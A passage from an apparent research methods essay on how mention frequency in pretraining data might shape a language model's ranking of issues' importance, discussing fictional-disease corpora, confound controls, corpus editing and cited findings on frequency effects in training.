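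The remaining 98 per cent of the corpus is filler, which mainly keeps the total amount of text constant across corpora. A comparison corpus with twice as many documents about the diseases needs 22 million fewer tokens of filler. Otherwise the second model would also train for longer, which could cause a difference between the two models.

The drawback of ordinary filler is that it teaches the model that coverage tends to go with size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that how often a country appears in the OLMo-2 models' pretraining text correlates with its area at 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Removing articles about real diseases would weaken this association but wouldn't eliminate it, since the model would also learn it from text about countries, companies and wars. A second set of runs, with entirely synthetic filler in which coverage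 and size are unrelated, would show how much of any preference for much-covered diseases depends on this association.

### What counts as a mention

In this design, a mention is one document that names a disease. Each document names only one disease and names it four times, so the number of documents is proportional to the number of times the name occurs. It therefore doesn't matter for the comparison which of the two the model responds to.

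The rule about names matters for learning as well as counting. In an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, which also includes their work on storage, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that replacing pronouns with a person's full name made facts about that person easier for the model to retrieve later.

Real corpora need a more elaborate definition of a mention, because real things have several names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* adds up variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States", and counts only occurrences in the data the model has processed up to a given checkpoint. In a fictional corpus, it is simpler to ban nicknames and abbreviations. Phrases like "the disease" don't count as mentions. It is also best to leave out documents that name two diseases, because they raise both counts and often compare the two.

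Training for more epochs doesn't change how often one disease appears in training relative to another, but it may make the model more likely to learn a death toll that the corpus rarely states. A report of the experiment should therefore give both the number of documents and the number of epochs.

### Exact repeats or paraphrases

The researcher could write ten documents about a disease and copy them a thousand times, or write 10,000 different ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that this choice can affect whether a model can answer questions about facts it has memorised. They invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small models on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, repeated many times,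 the models could recite it almost perfectly but answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

Sentence order mattered more than wording. Five differently worded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41 per cent, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70 per cent. The paper's analysis of the models' internal states suggests that, without enough variety, a model links an employer to all the facts before it in the biography rather than to the person's name. A question that gives only the name then fails to retrieve the employer. The death toll of a fictional disease should therefore appear at different points in a document, often close to the disease's name.

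Later work gives qualified support for varying the text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on a repeated statement of a fact with training on varied examples. After training on repeated statements, models often gave answers that were only roughly right, so accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. The gap appeared on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others, which is closer to judging importance than reciting a number is.

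Paraphrases do not always help. Lee and colleagues found that, at a small batch size, a 7-billion-weight model trained on exact repeats got sharply worse after about 20 exposures, while one that cycled through the original and nine paraphrases kept improving until about 40. At larger batch sizes, exact repeats did almost as well as paraphrases, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting. Paraphrasing slightly hurt the 1-billion-weight model.

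Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases helped when they trained with batches of 96 text segments, while Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases hurt with batches of 2,048. Lee and colleagues argue that batch size explains the difference. This is plausible, but the two earlier studies also differed in other ways, so Lee and colleagues' results show only that batch size *can* produce such a reversal.

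Rewriting a document in a different genre may teach a model more than paraphrasing it does. Lee and colleagues turned each document into a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers, and kept the total number of tokens the same. In a test that closely followed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions was 37.5 per cent with paraphrases alone and 40.3 per cent with the new genres added. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little. By contrast, Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the least improvement from training on structured lists of facts, even though the models had memorised most of the lists.

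The main corpus should therefore consist of distinct documents in several genres, with the same mix for every disease. Exact copies would also make the results hard to interpret. A disease with ten documents copied 1,000 times each would be far past the point where overfitting might start, so a difference between it and a rarely mentioned disease could be a side effect of memorisation. Copying can also damage the whole model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating even a small part of the training data made models worse at predicting new text.

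When every document is distinct, a disease with more mentions also appears in more varied contexts, and the model might respond to the variety instead of the count. A side experiment can test this by replacing the 10,000 distinct documents about each of the most-mentioned diseases with 100 distinct documents copied 100 times each. If these diseases still rank as high, variety doesn't explain their ranking.

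### Moving names around the grid

Some names will have an advantage however carefully the researcher matches them. If "Dorvane disease" always has 10,000 documents, the researcher can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of its mention count. Training several models, with the names in different cells of the grid each time, solves this problem. In sixteen runs, every name can occupy every cell once. With fewer runs, the researcher can assign names to cells at random for each run.

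Comparing a name's results across runs cannot separate the effects of mention count and deaths if the two always change together. This happens with the shortcut of moving every name up one level of both in each run, returning from the top level to the bottom. The grid is still filled correctly every time, but a name that starts with the fewest documents and the fewest deaths will always have matching levels of both.

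A few extra names should have no documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about two-thirds of their invented events. Its accuracy on four-option questions about those events rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the events it hadn't trained on also rose, from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent. Most of the gain therefore didn't require learning the particular facts, and may have come from learning what the documents and answers were like in general. Some wrong options were easy to rule out, which helps to explain why accuracy started above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In the disease experiment, four unmentioned names would show how often the model gives the "right" death toll without having learned it, and how important it judges a disease it has never encountered.

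### Fixing the number of magnitude statements

The main control is to give every disease the same number of documents that state its death toll, and vary only the number that mention the disease without the toll. This keeps the extra mentions from also teaching the model the death toll.

| Documents per disease | Stating the death toll | Omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
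| 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

Of the 44,440 documents, 160 state a death toll. Those 160 should also state the facts about region, severity and age groups, so that the number of times those facts appear is fixed as well.

The least-mentioned diseases limit statements of the toll to ten documents, which may be too few for the model to learn the figure. Stating the toll five times in each document only partly solves this. After the first statement, the model can predict the number by copying it from earlier in the document, so the repeats do little to make it store the number in its weights.

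Raising the lowest level to 100 documents is better. The four levels would then be 100, 464, 2,154 and 10,000 documents, still evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and every disease could have 100 documents that state its toll. The corpus would grow only slightly, to about 51,000 documents or 2.3 per cent of the text. However, the most-mentioned diseases would have 100 times as many documents as the least-mentioned ones, instead of 1,000 times. A small pilot could show whether the higher minimum is necessary by training a model on a few diseases with 10, 20, 50 and 100 toll-stating documents each, with no other mentions, and measuring magnitude recall for each.

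Additional diseases that never appear in the test might also help the model learn to associate death tolls with names. Allen-Zhu and Li started with training text that had one biography for each person in a group, and added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the second group only. Accuracy on questions about the *first* group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the text about those people had not changed. The added text had to be similar in form, and general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Someone could therefore add 1,000 more fictional diseases, each with ten documents that state its death toll. This would add 5 million tokens. The number of documents should be the same for every added disease, so that the model doesn't learn a link between coverage and size from them.

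How well a model learns about one disease depends on what else is in the corpus, so recall for a disease covered by 10 documents in one corpus may not hold in another.

### Words that carry importance

The 44,280 documents without a death toll still need a subject, and most writing about a disease hints at how much it matters. A report of a minister's visit to a crowded ward suggests that the disease is serious, whereas a document about the origin of the disease's name or the storage temperature of laboratory samples reveals much less.

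The most obvious leaks are words such as "crisis" and "urgent". As with the death toll, the *number* of such statements has to be the same for every disease. Using them at the same rate isn't enough, because if one document in twenty calls its disease a crisis, a disease with 10,000 documents is called a crisis 500 times, and one with 10 documents once or not at all. For documents that omit the toll, the safest number is zero.

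A document's wording can also hint at the death toll. If the writing instructions include a toll of a million deaths, the language model may use a graver tone even when told not to give the figure. The researcher can prevent this by leaving the toll out of the instructions and using a placeholder for the disease's name. After all the documents are written, a program randomly assigns them to diseases and fills in the names. The wording then cannot depend systematically on a disease's place in the grid.

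The finished corpus still needs an audit. The simplest check is to count how often certain words appear for each disease, including less obvious ones such as "outbreak", "widespread", "rare" and "mild". In the closest published example, Lee and colleagues worried that their rewritten documents might contain the answers to their test questions more often than the originals did. They counted the answer phrases in both and found that they occurred less often in the rewritten documents. In a corpus of fictional diseases, the phrases to count would include those in the planned importance questions, such as "most serious" and "top priority".

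A word list misses anything its author didn't think of. A second check is to take a sample of documents that don't state the death toll, hide the disease's name, and ask a separate language model to guess which of the four tolls each disease has. With 2,000 documents split equally among the four tolls, random guessing should be right between about 23 and 27 per cent of the time. A higher score means that the text contains clues to the death toll. The same model can rate how serious each disease sounds. These ratings should be near the bottom of the scale for all the documents, because even a slight suggestion of seriousness adds up over 10,000 of them.

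The most direct check is to train a model on the corpus without the 160 documents that state death tolls. The researcher still assigns every disease a toll, but no document in the training corpus states it. If the model prefers diseases with higher assigned tolls, and still does after the researcher swaps the diseases' names, the remaining documents contain clues to the tolls.

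## Changing how often a real issue appears in an existing corpus

A researcher can control every document about a fictional disease, but experiments on fictional diseases can't show whether more coverage of a *real* disease would change how a model ranks it. Testing that requires editing the kind of text that models ordinarily train on. Researchers have edited such text for other purposes, such as evening out how often countries appear or filtering out discussion of AI. An edited corpus is more realistic than an invented one, but the researcher has much less control over what else changes with the mention count.

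*Rewriting History* describes a general procedure for such edits. The procedure requires a model whose developers have published the training text, the order in which the model processed it, and checkpoints saved during training. The study used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

### Repeating part of a training run

The study's main experiment tested how models learn facts that link two names, such as "Paris is the capital of France." It had five steps.

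1. The researchers selected facts that the model learned at a particular checkpoint. The model had to choose the right answer there for the first time and keep choosing it until a much later checkpoint.
2. In the text that the model processed just before that checkpoint, they searched for documents containing both names.
3. They replaced these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training text. Over 96 per cent of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the original.
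4. They went back to the checkpoint before the edited text and repeated that stretch of training. They also restored the optimiser state, the running record of past adjustments that affects the size of the next ones. The remaining documents kept their original order.
5. They tested the new model on the selected facts and on control items, which were all the other facts in the test.

Removing the documents with both names reduced learning in both models, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. When the researchers removed every document containing *either* name, the models no longer learned the facts at all, but this edit replaced 17.3 to 43.7 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on the control items hardly changed, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation.

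Documents that name only Paris or only France therefore seem to help a model learn how the two are related. If the same is true of diseases, documents that mention a disease without its death toll could still help a model recall that death toll.

The opposite edit moved documents containing both names forward from later in the training text. Its results are evidence that extra documents help a model learn but don't guarantee that it will.

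Two runs from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order, still gave different results. The researchers attribute this to noise from splitting the computation across many processors, and they ran each version of the main experiment five times. The noise was large in another of their experiments, which removed documents relevant to multiple-choice exam questions. They had picked questions that the original run answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100 per cent, but repeats of that run on unedited text averaged only 78.0 to 89.8 per cent, depending on the model and the set of questions.

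A researcher who compared an edited run only with the original run would mistake those 10 to 22 points for an effect of the edit. Choosing a disease because the original model ranked it unusually high would lead to the same mistake. The right comparison is with several new runs on the unedited text.

### Finding and changing the documents about one disease

Noma is a gangrene that destroys the tissues of the mouth and face, mostly in malnourished young children. It is a useful example because it gets little coverage. The researcher would first list its other names, such as "cancrum oris" and "gangrenous stomatitis", and their equivalents in other languages. A search for "noma" alone would also return articles about a Copenhagen restaurant and a radio technique called NOMA, so the search should require a second word such as "disease" or "gangrene".

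A filter for documents about an issue can pick up unrelated documents or miss relevant ones, so both errors need checking. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, checked both when they searched a corpus for passive sentences. Ten of 500 sentences that their filter labelled as passive were not passive, and the filter missed 24 of 500 likely passives that a cruder search found. In an experiment that thins out documents about noma, missed documents matter more because they stay in the corpus, so a model meant to train on 100 documents about the disease might train on 150.

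A correctly matched document may still say little about the disease. *Rewriting History* used GPT-5 to judge whether the documents matched to a question contained enough information to answer it. Between 9.8 and 61.3 per cent did, depending on the questions and the search method. GPT-5 agreed only moderately with one of the researchers, who judged a sample by hand. So the number of documents that name noma could be several times the number that contain any information about its size.

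To cut coverage of an issue to a tenth, the researcher would replace a random nine-tenths of the documents that mention it with others of the same length. To increase coverage, they could add documents about the issue from parts of the corpus that the training run would not otherwise reach. This avoids the problems of copies and paraphrases, but the corpus may not contain enough unused documents about a disease as obscure as noma.

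How far the mention count can change also depends on when the edit begins. Suppose noma appears at an even rate throughout training. If the researcher removes every mention between steps 2,500 and 3,000, one of the ranges the study edited, the model will still have seen five-sixths of the usual mentions by step 3,000. Doubling the total by that step would require seven times the usual number of mentions during those 500 steps, and raising it tenfold would require 55 times. Starting earlier makes large changes easier, but a model that has barely begun training may not give meaningful answers about importance. Editing the whole corpus and training from the beginning avoids this trade-off but takes much more compute.

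When mentions occur during training may matter as well as their total number. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the edited steps made up at most 7 per cent of the training so far, yet removing all documents with either name from those steps was enough to prevent learning. The researchers had selected facts that the model was just about to learn, so recent text may matter less for a disease the model learned about long ago. Still, a report of the experiment should state how many mentions there were and when in training they occurred.

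### What changes along with the count

Documents about noma differ from the rest of the corpus in many ways, and adding or removing them changes all of these at once.

| What changes | When documents about noma are added | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | More text about malnutrition, facial surgery and West Africa | Take out documents on the same topics that don't name noma |
| Sources | More medical journals and charity appeals | Take out equally many documents from each kind of source |
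| Associated words | "Neglected", "devastating" and "children" appear near the name more often | Add documents that don't use these words |
| Magnitude statements | More estimates of cases and deaths, some of them old or contradictory | Add only documents without an estimate |
| Other issues | More mentions of diseases that the same documents discuss | Leave out documents that name another disease in the test |

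Applying every remedy would leave few documents, and those would be unusual. A researcher will probably have to control some side effects and measure the others.

One of them can be tested directly. *Rewriting History* replaced the documents that contained both names with either random documents or documents that expressed the same kind of relation between different names, such as another country and its capital. Both replacements reduced learning by a similar amount, which suggests that learning depended on the specific names rather than the general topic. An equivalent test for noma would compare random replacements with documents about other childhood diseases. The result may not be the same, because topic could matter more for a judgment of importance than for a fact about a capital city.

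A smaller edit would only replace the name "noma" with "the disease" in nine-tenths of the documents. The topic mix, the sources and nearly all the words in the corpus would stay the same. *Rewriting History* made a similar edit to test gender bias, swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mention stereotypically male or female professions. This reduced the models' bias, although it changed at most 0.7 per cent of the tokens. In the experiment on facts, replacing whole documents changed up to 8.5 per cent of the tokens even in the milder version.

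Changing the name has drawbacks too. The model may still associate a document with noma if it describes gangrene of the face in malnourished children, even without the word. If the document also gives a death toll, the edit separates that figure from the name, so researchers should leave such documents unedited. The method can also only reduce coverage, because writing "noma" into documents about other diseases would raise its mention count but teach the model false information about it.

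### Absolute and relative mention counts

Multiplying the documents about noma by ten gives the model more text about the disease, both in total and relative to a better-known disease such as rabies. These two changes could have different effects. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, separated them for verbs. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on English Wikipedia and tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects, as in "the section adds" rather than "the section add".

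The researchers chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them, and then put back a chosen number of those sentences. To vary absolute frequency, they trained nine models in which each verb's singular and plural forms appeared equally often, from once each to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. To vary relative frequency, they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. As the other form became more common, the models made more errors when the fixed form was correct.

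The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell from BERT's internal states whether a verb was singular or plural. The classifiers did badly on rare verbs, so the model had probably not learned which form was which. But when a verb form merely had a much more common rival, the classifiers did no worse than usual, and BERT still tended to produce the rival. It had the information it needed and did not act on it. (Or it may never have learned the agreement rule for such verbs, a possibility that the paper leaves open.)

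The parallel with issues is close, although choosing a verb form is much simpler than judging importance. The model may never learn noma's death toll if the corpus has few documents about it in absolute terms. If noma merely has far fewer documents than rabies, the model may learn both tolls and still judge rabies more important. Four versions of the corpus would help to separate these effects (the counts are illustrative).

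| Version | Documents about noma | Documents about rabies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Both thinned | 100 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Noma multiplied | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Rabies thinned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

If the model's choice between the two diseases depends only on the ratio of their mentions, it should be the same in the original corpus as when both are thinned, and the same when noma is multiplied as when rabies is thinned. If absolute counts matter because they help the model learn the death tolls, thinning both diseases should lower magnitude recall and change the choices too. The "rabies thinned" version leaves every document about noma unchanged, so if noma still gains on rabies there, side effects of adding noma documents cannot be the reason.

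Wei and colleagues let the size of the corpus vary with the number of sentences they put back. The size varied by less than 1 per cent, and the models trained with the most and fewest of these sentences were almost equally good at filling in missing words in general (59.96 and 59.91 per cent correct). Documents about one obscure disease would make even less difference.

### Matching one item's counts to another's

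Leong and Linzen edited a corpus to find out why some English verbs sound wrong in the passive. For example, "One hour was lasted by the meeting" sounds wrong, while "The cup was dropped by a boy" sounds fine. One possible reason is frequency, since people often hear "last" in the active and almost never in the passive. Another is meaning, since the meeting doesn't affect the hour. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on 100 million words of web text and measured how much lower a probability each model assigned to a passive sentence than to its active counterpart.

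In the original corpus, "drop" appeared in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, and "last" in 723 active and 4 passive ones. The researchers deleted sentences with "drop" until 3,253 active and 18 passive ones remained, matching the active-to-passive ratio of "last". They did this for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each edited corpus. In all 12 cases, the passive of the edited verb became less acceptable to the models, while unedited verbs showed no significant change. But in 11 cases it remained more acceptable than the passive of the verb it had been matched to. Frequency therefore caused only part of the difference between the verbs.

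An experiment on issues could use the same logic. If a model ranks rabies above noma, the researcher would equalize their mention counts and see how much of the gap remains. Any remaining gap must come from something other than the current counts, such as what the documents report about each disease.

Leong and Linzen also changed the contexts of a verb while keeping its count the same. They replaced "dropped" with "lasted" in some active sentences and removed the same number of sentences that originally contained "last". Some of the edited sentences were odd, such as one about people "lasting off samples of gluten-free products". Similar edits made the passives of "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable, but had no consistent effect on "last". The researchers suggest this is because they edited only sentences with a direct object, and "last" mostly appears without one. Even their larger edit,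 which replaced 70 per cent of the eligible sentences, affected only 9.1 per cent of the uses of "last". An edit to English news articles about noma could fail for the same reason if most coverage of the disease is in medical journals or in French.

Their last experiment is the closest to a crossed design. They inserted an invented verb into 0 to 2,000 active sentences and never used it in the passive. In some corpora, the verb appeared only where the action strongly affects its object, as when a mob boss murders a rival, and in others only where the effect is small or absent, as when a property borders a park. Sentences that didn't receive the invented verb kept their original one, so the amount of text stayed constant.

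The passive became less acceptable as the number of active sentences increased. The effect of meaning was much smaller and only just significant (p = 0.049), and the paper contradicts itself about its direction. The results section reports that the passive was less acceptable for verbs with strongly affected objects, contrary to the hypothesis, but the general discussion reports that it was more acceptable. The finding about meaning is too uncertain to rely on, but varying count and content separately within a fixed set of sentences is still a good method for studying issues.

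It also takes a fair amount of computing time. Each model in the experiments that edited existing sentences took two days to train. At that rate, training five models on each of the four noma and rabies corpora, one after another, would take 40 days, even though the models would be very small.

### Whether opposite changes have opposite effects

Tripling the documents about noma might raise noma's rank by more or less than tripling those about rabies would lower it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, found that opposite changes can have unequal effects. They studied verbs such as "donate", which people use in "donated the books to the library" but not in "donated the library the books". According to the theory of statistical preemption, people reject the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second would have worked as well.

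The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on sets of 5,000 sentences made from templates rather than on an edited natural corpus, and repeated this with five seeds. For ten verbs, they measured how much higher the model's surprisal was for the unusual form than for the usual one, in bits per word. Tripling how often the usual form appeared increased this difference by 0.73, while tripling the unusual form reduced it by 0.29. Making the two forms equally frequent reduced it by 0.43.

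A model that responded only to the logarithm of the ratio between the two forms would shift by the same amount in each direction. Guo and colleagues go too far in arguing that the asymmetry rules out simple sensitivity to frequency and supports preemption, as they partly concede in their discussion of limitations. GPT-2 had already processed far more examples of the usual forms during pretraining, so one condition reinforced an existing pattern and the other worked against it. Fine-tuning also adds to what the model learned from its original text, so tripling a form in the new sentences does not triple the model's total exposure to it.

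Their other results fit the evidence from BERT better. The size of the shift correlated at 0.84 with the change in the ratio between the two forms, but only at 0.41 with the raw change in frequency. This again suggests that relative counts matter more than absolute ones, at least when a model chooses between two ways of saying the same thing.

Real diseases have the same problem of unequal starting points. If a model has already processed ten times as much text about rabies as about noma, it may respond differently to additional text about each, whatever it uses to judge importance. A researcher could test this by choosing two diseases with similar coverage that the model ranks about equally, then tripling the coverage of each in separate runs. If the shifts are equal and opposite for this pair but not for noma and rabies, the unequal start probably explains the difference.

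## Training a small model from scratch

A model trained from scratch has processed no text before the experiment, so it starts with no learned tendency to favor any disease. However, a model that a university group can afford to train many times has at most a few hundred million weights, which may be too few for it to learn death tolls or compare them.

The closest existing experiment is in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, by Chan, Huang and colleagues. They asked models which of two countries is larger, such as France or Brazil. Brazil has about fifteen times the area of France, but the OLMo-2 models' pretraining text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that judges by mentions rather than area would choose France.

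Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 163 million weights on part of the OLMo-2 text. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences containing correct comparisons. Each began "By total area, among the two countries A and B, the larger country is" and ended with the right name. These sentences made up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent of the text. The corpus contained about 1.1 billion tokens (the appendix gives figures nearer to 1.0 billion). Each two-epoch run took about two hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, and the researchers ran every condition with three seeds.

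### Working out what the model relies on

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and tested it on pairs of countries in both orders. They counted the model as choosing whichever name had the higher probability at the first token where the two names differ. At each checkpoint they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability, here the probability that the model picks the first-named country. It had three predictors:

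- Frequency is the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' mention counts up to that checkpoint.
- Position is a constant that captures any general preference for the first or last name in the prompt.
- Value is the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' true areas.

To measure how much each predictor matters, they removed it from the regression and recorded how far accuracy fell, which they call the drop-one accuracy. As a hypothetical example, if the full regression predicted 85 per cent of the model's choices, but only 70 per cent without frequency, the drop-one accuracy of frequency would be 15 percentage points.

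This measure has two weaknesses for an experiment on issues. It shows how useful a predictor is, but not how much a tenfold difference in mentions changes the model's choices, so it can't provide an exchange rate. It can also understate the role of correlated predictors, such as mentions and area for countries, because when one is missing, the other partly takes its place. A crossed design avoids this second problem.

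### Frequency first and true size last

Regardless of how many artificial sentences the text contained, frequency was the best predictor at step 200, after about 52 million tokens, and had faded by step 1,000. Step 200 was the first saved checkpoint, so the peak may have come earlier. Later results depended on the artificial sentences.

| Share of artificial sentences | Tokens of them per epoch | After the frequency phase |
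|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Choice by position until the end |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | Choice by position until the end |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | Choice by position, then by true area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | about 10 million | Choice by true area within the first 1,000 steps |

There are 23,220 possible pairs of countries. If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, the 0.01 per cent corpus had roughly 5,000 comparisons per epoch and the 0.1 per cent corpus had 50,000. Learning the task therefore takes between one comparison for every five pairs and two for every pair.

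A model could pass this test by memorising the answer for each pair. To check for this, Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the pairs out of the artificial sentences in a run where those sentences made up 1 per cent of the text. The value predictor rose to about the same level on the missing pairs as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But every country still appeared in other comparisons, and the model could have built up a ranking from those without learning any country's area. The researchers did not ask the model for the areas, so the experiment has no equivalent of magnitude recall.

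The early frequency phase may have little to do with comparing countries. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Early in training, the probability a model gives a word mostly tracks how common the word is. Later, the probability tracks how often the word follows the one before it, and then how often the word follows longer sequences. This order was the same in three quite different model designs.

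Early in training, the model should therefore favor frequently mentioned diseases, whatever the question is. A researcher who tested only an early checkpoint could mistake this for a judgment about importance.

### Evening out the mentions

Chan and colleagues also varied how evenly the text mentioned different countries. They made mentions roughly equal in the ordinary text, in the artificial sentences, in both or in neither. They kept artificial sentences at 0.1 per cent throughout. The most-mentioned country appeared 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned one when both parts were uneven, and 11 times as often when both were even.

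The frequency phase was strong whenever the ordinary text was uneven and much weaker when it was even. When both parts were even, the phase almost disappeared, and the models learned to choose by area earliest and most fully. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this is causal evidence that uneven mentions produce the frequency phase.

The models trained on even text may have given mentions just as much weight as the models trained on uneven text. Suppose every tenfold advantage in mentions adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing a country. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its predictors.) Mentions could then shift the log-odds by up to 3.8 in the uneven text but by only about 1 in the even text. The frequency phase would look weaker with even text although the weight on mentions was the same. An experiment on issues should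 keep the range of mention counts wide and report the regression weights.

The faster learning also has more than one possible explanation. Evening out how often each country appears in the artificial sentences gives rarely mentioned countries more correct comparisons, which would help even if the model did not favour frequent names. Evening out the ordinary text changes its subjects, because the researchers had to select different passages, for example fewer about United States politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

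When the task was instead to say which of two people was born more recently, the early frequency phase was strong when the *artificial* sentences were uneven. The researchers suggest that this is because ordinary text mentions people much less than countries. The most-mentioned person appeared 9,598 times and the most-mentioned country 165,998 times, so the artificial sentences made up a larger share of a person's mentions. In an experiment on issues, any example questions about the tested diseases would also add to the number of times those diseases are mentioned.

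Some frequency bias remained late in training, when models trained on uneven text were still more accurate if the larger country was also mentioned more. Part of this advantage may be due to differences in area, which the paper did not hold constant when it grouped pairs by their ratio of mentions. Large countries tend to get more mentions, so when the larger country has far more mentions, the gap in area is probably also wider and the question easier. However, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found a similar advantage in fully trained models after balancing several other cues, which makes a real effect more likely.

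### The same phases in larger models

The researchers then applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The models were trained on ordinary text without any artificial sentences. The test covered nine comparisons, including the populations of American states and the box-office takings of films. For each comparison, they asked once for the larger item and once for the smaller, which made 18 variants.

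At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of the 18 variants. For country area, all four models followed frequency first and then position. The 32-billion-weight model began to follow true area after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model after about 1 trillion, but the two smaller models never did.

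Even the first public checkpoints come after several billion tokens of training, so Chan and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 training steps for the smallest model. In seven of the nine comparisons, frequency was the strongest predictor at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards. In the other two, value was the strongest predictor, but the researchers put this down to noise because the model did poorly on those tasks even at the end of training.

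Accuracy alone would not have shown these phases. On country comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 66.8 per cent of the time after 9 billion tokens and 64.7 per cent at the end of training. It had probably not learned the countries' areas by the earlier checkpoint, since it could be right more than half the time by choosing the country mentioned more often. Among pairs of the sixteen fictional diseases that differ in both mentions and deaths, choosing the disease mentioned more often would be right only half the time.

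The preference for a position can be very strong. When asked who was born more recently, the 32-billion-weight model at one checkpoint chose the second-named person in both orders for 72.5 per cent of pairs. Answers from a model this biased would give almost no information about which disease it ranks as more important. Asking every question in both orders at least reveals this bias.

### From countries to issues

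These experiments don't show how a model would judge importance. The countries' areas never changed, so the researchers could not test the same name with a different size. They varied how evenly the text mentioned countries overall, so the experiment can't show what would happen if one country had ten times as many mentions and the rest stayed the same. The models that learned to choose by area had also trained on sentences that gave the right answer. A country's area is a fact, but judging importance also involves deciding how much size should count.

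Replacing the countries with the sixteen fictional diseases would solve the first two problems, because the researcher could assign each name any mention count and any death toll. The other two problems depend on what the model learns about answering the question, which matters only once it has learned the death tolls.

### How large a model, and how much text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model may learn almost nothing from a small part of its training text. They trained models of various sizes on a mix of invented biographies and web text. A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up a quarter of the text or less. Its accuracy improved steadily only when their share rose above about 30 per cent. A model with 410 million weights,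 trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text and 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent.

Longer training did not help below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, the 70-million-weight model still had near-zero accuracy after being trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the total prediction error, so capacity goes to whatever reduces that error most. If a fact is rare enough, using capacity to predict web text slightly better reduces the error more than using it to store the fact.

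In their theory, whether a model learns a single fact depends on the fact's frequency, meaning how often it appears per token of training text. The minimum frequency needed for learning falls as the model grows. In a test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, this minimum was roughly proportional to *M*<sup>−1.15</sup>, where *M* is the number of weights. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. Going from 163 million to 410 million weights would let a model learn facts about three times as rare.

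The threshold may not be a serious obstacle for the fictional diseases. In the 70-million-weight runs, at a share of 30 per cent, each biography appeared about once every 110 million tokens. If 100 documents state each disease's death toll in a corpus of 1.1 billion tokens, the toll appears once every 11 million. With only ten such documents, it would appear about as rarely as the biographies at the threshold. The comparison is rough because a death toll may be easier or harder to learn than a biography.

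The total number of exposures is probably a bigger problem. At the 30 per cent threshold, each biography had appeared about 300 times over the whole run. With 100 documents stating each death toll, two epochs give only 200 exposures per toll. Ten passes over the disease documents, each mixed with new web text, would give 1,000 exposures without making the tolls any rarer. That run would use about 11 billion tokens and take roughly 11 hours on the same four processors.

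The pilot that varies the number of documents stating death tolls should therefore use the same model size and mixture of text as the main experiment. If the smaller model does not use death tolls, a version with 410 million weights would help show whether the smaller one lacked the capacity to learn them.

### Teaching the question without teaching the answer

Without example comparisons, the small models chose by position. A model in an issue experiment will probably need some examples too. But if these examples rank the sixteen diseases by deaths, they teach the model the preference the experiment is supposed to measure.

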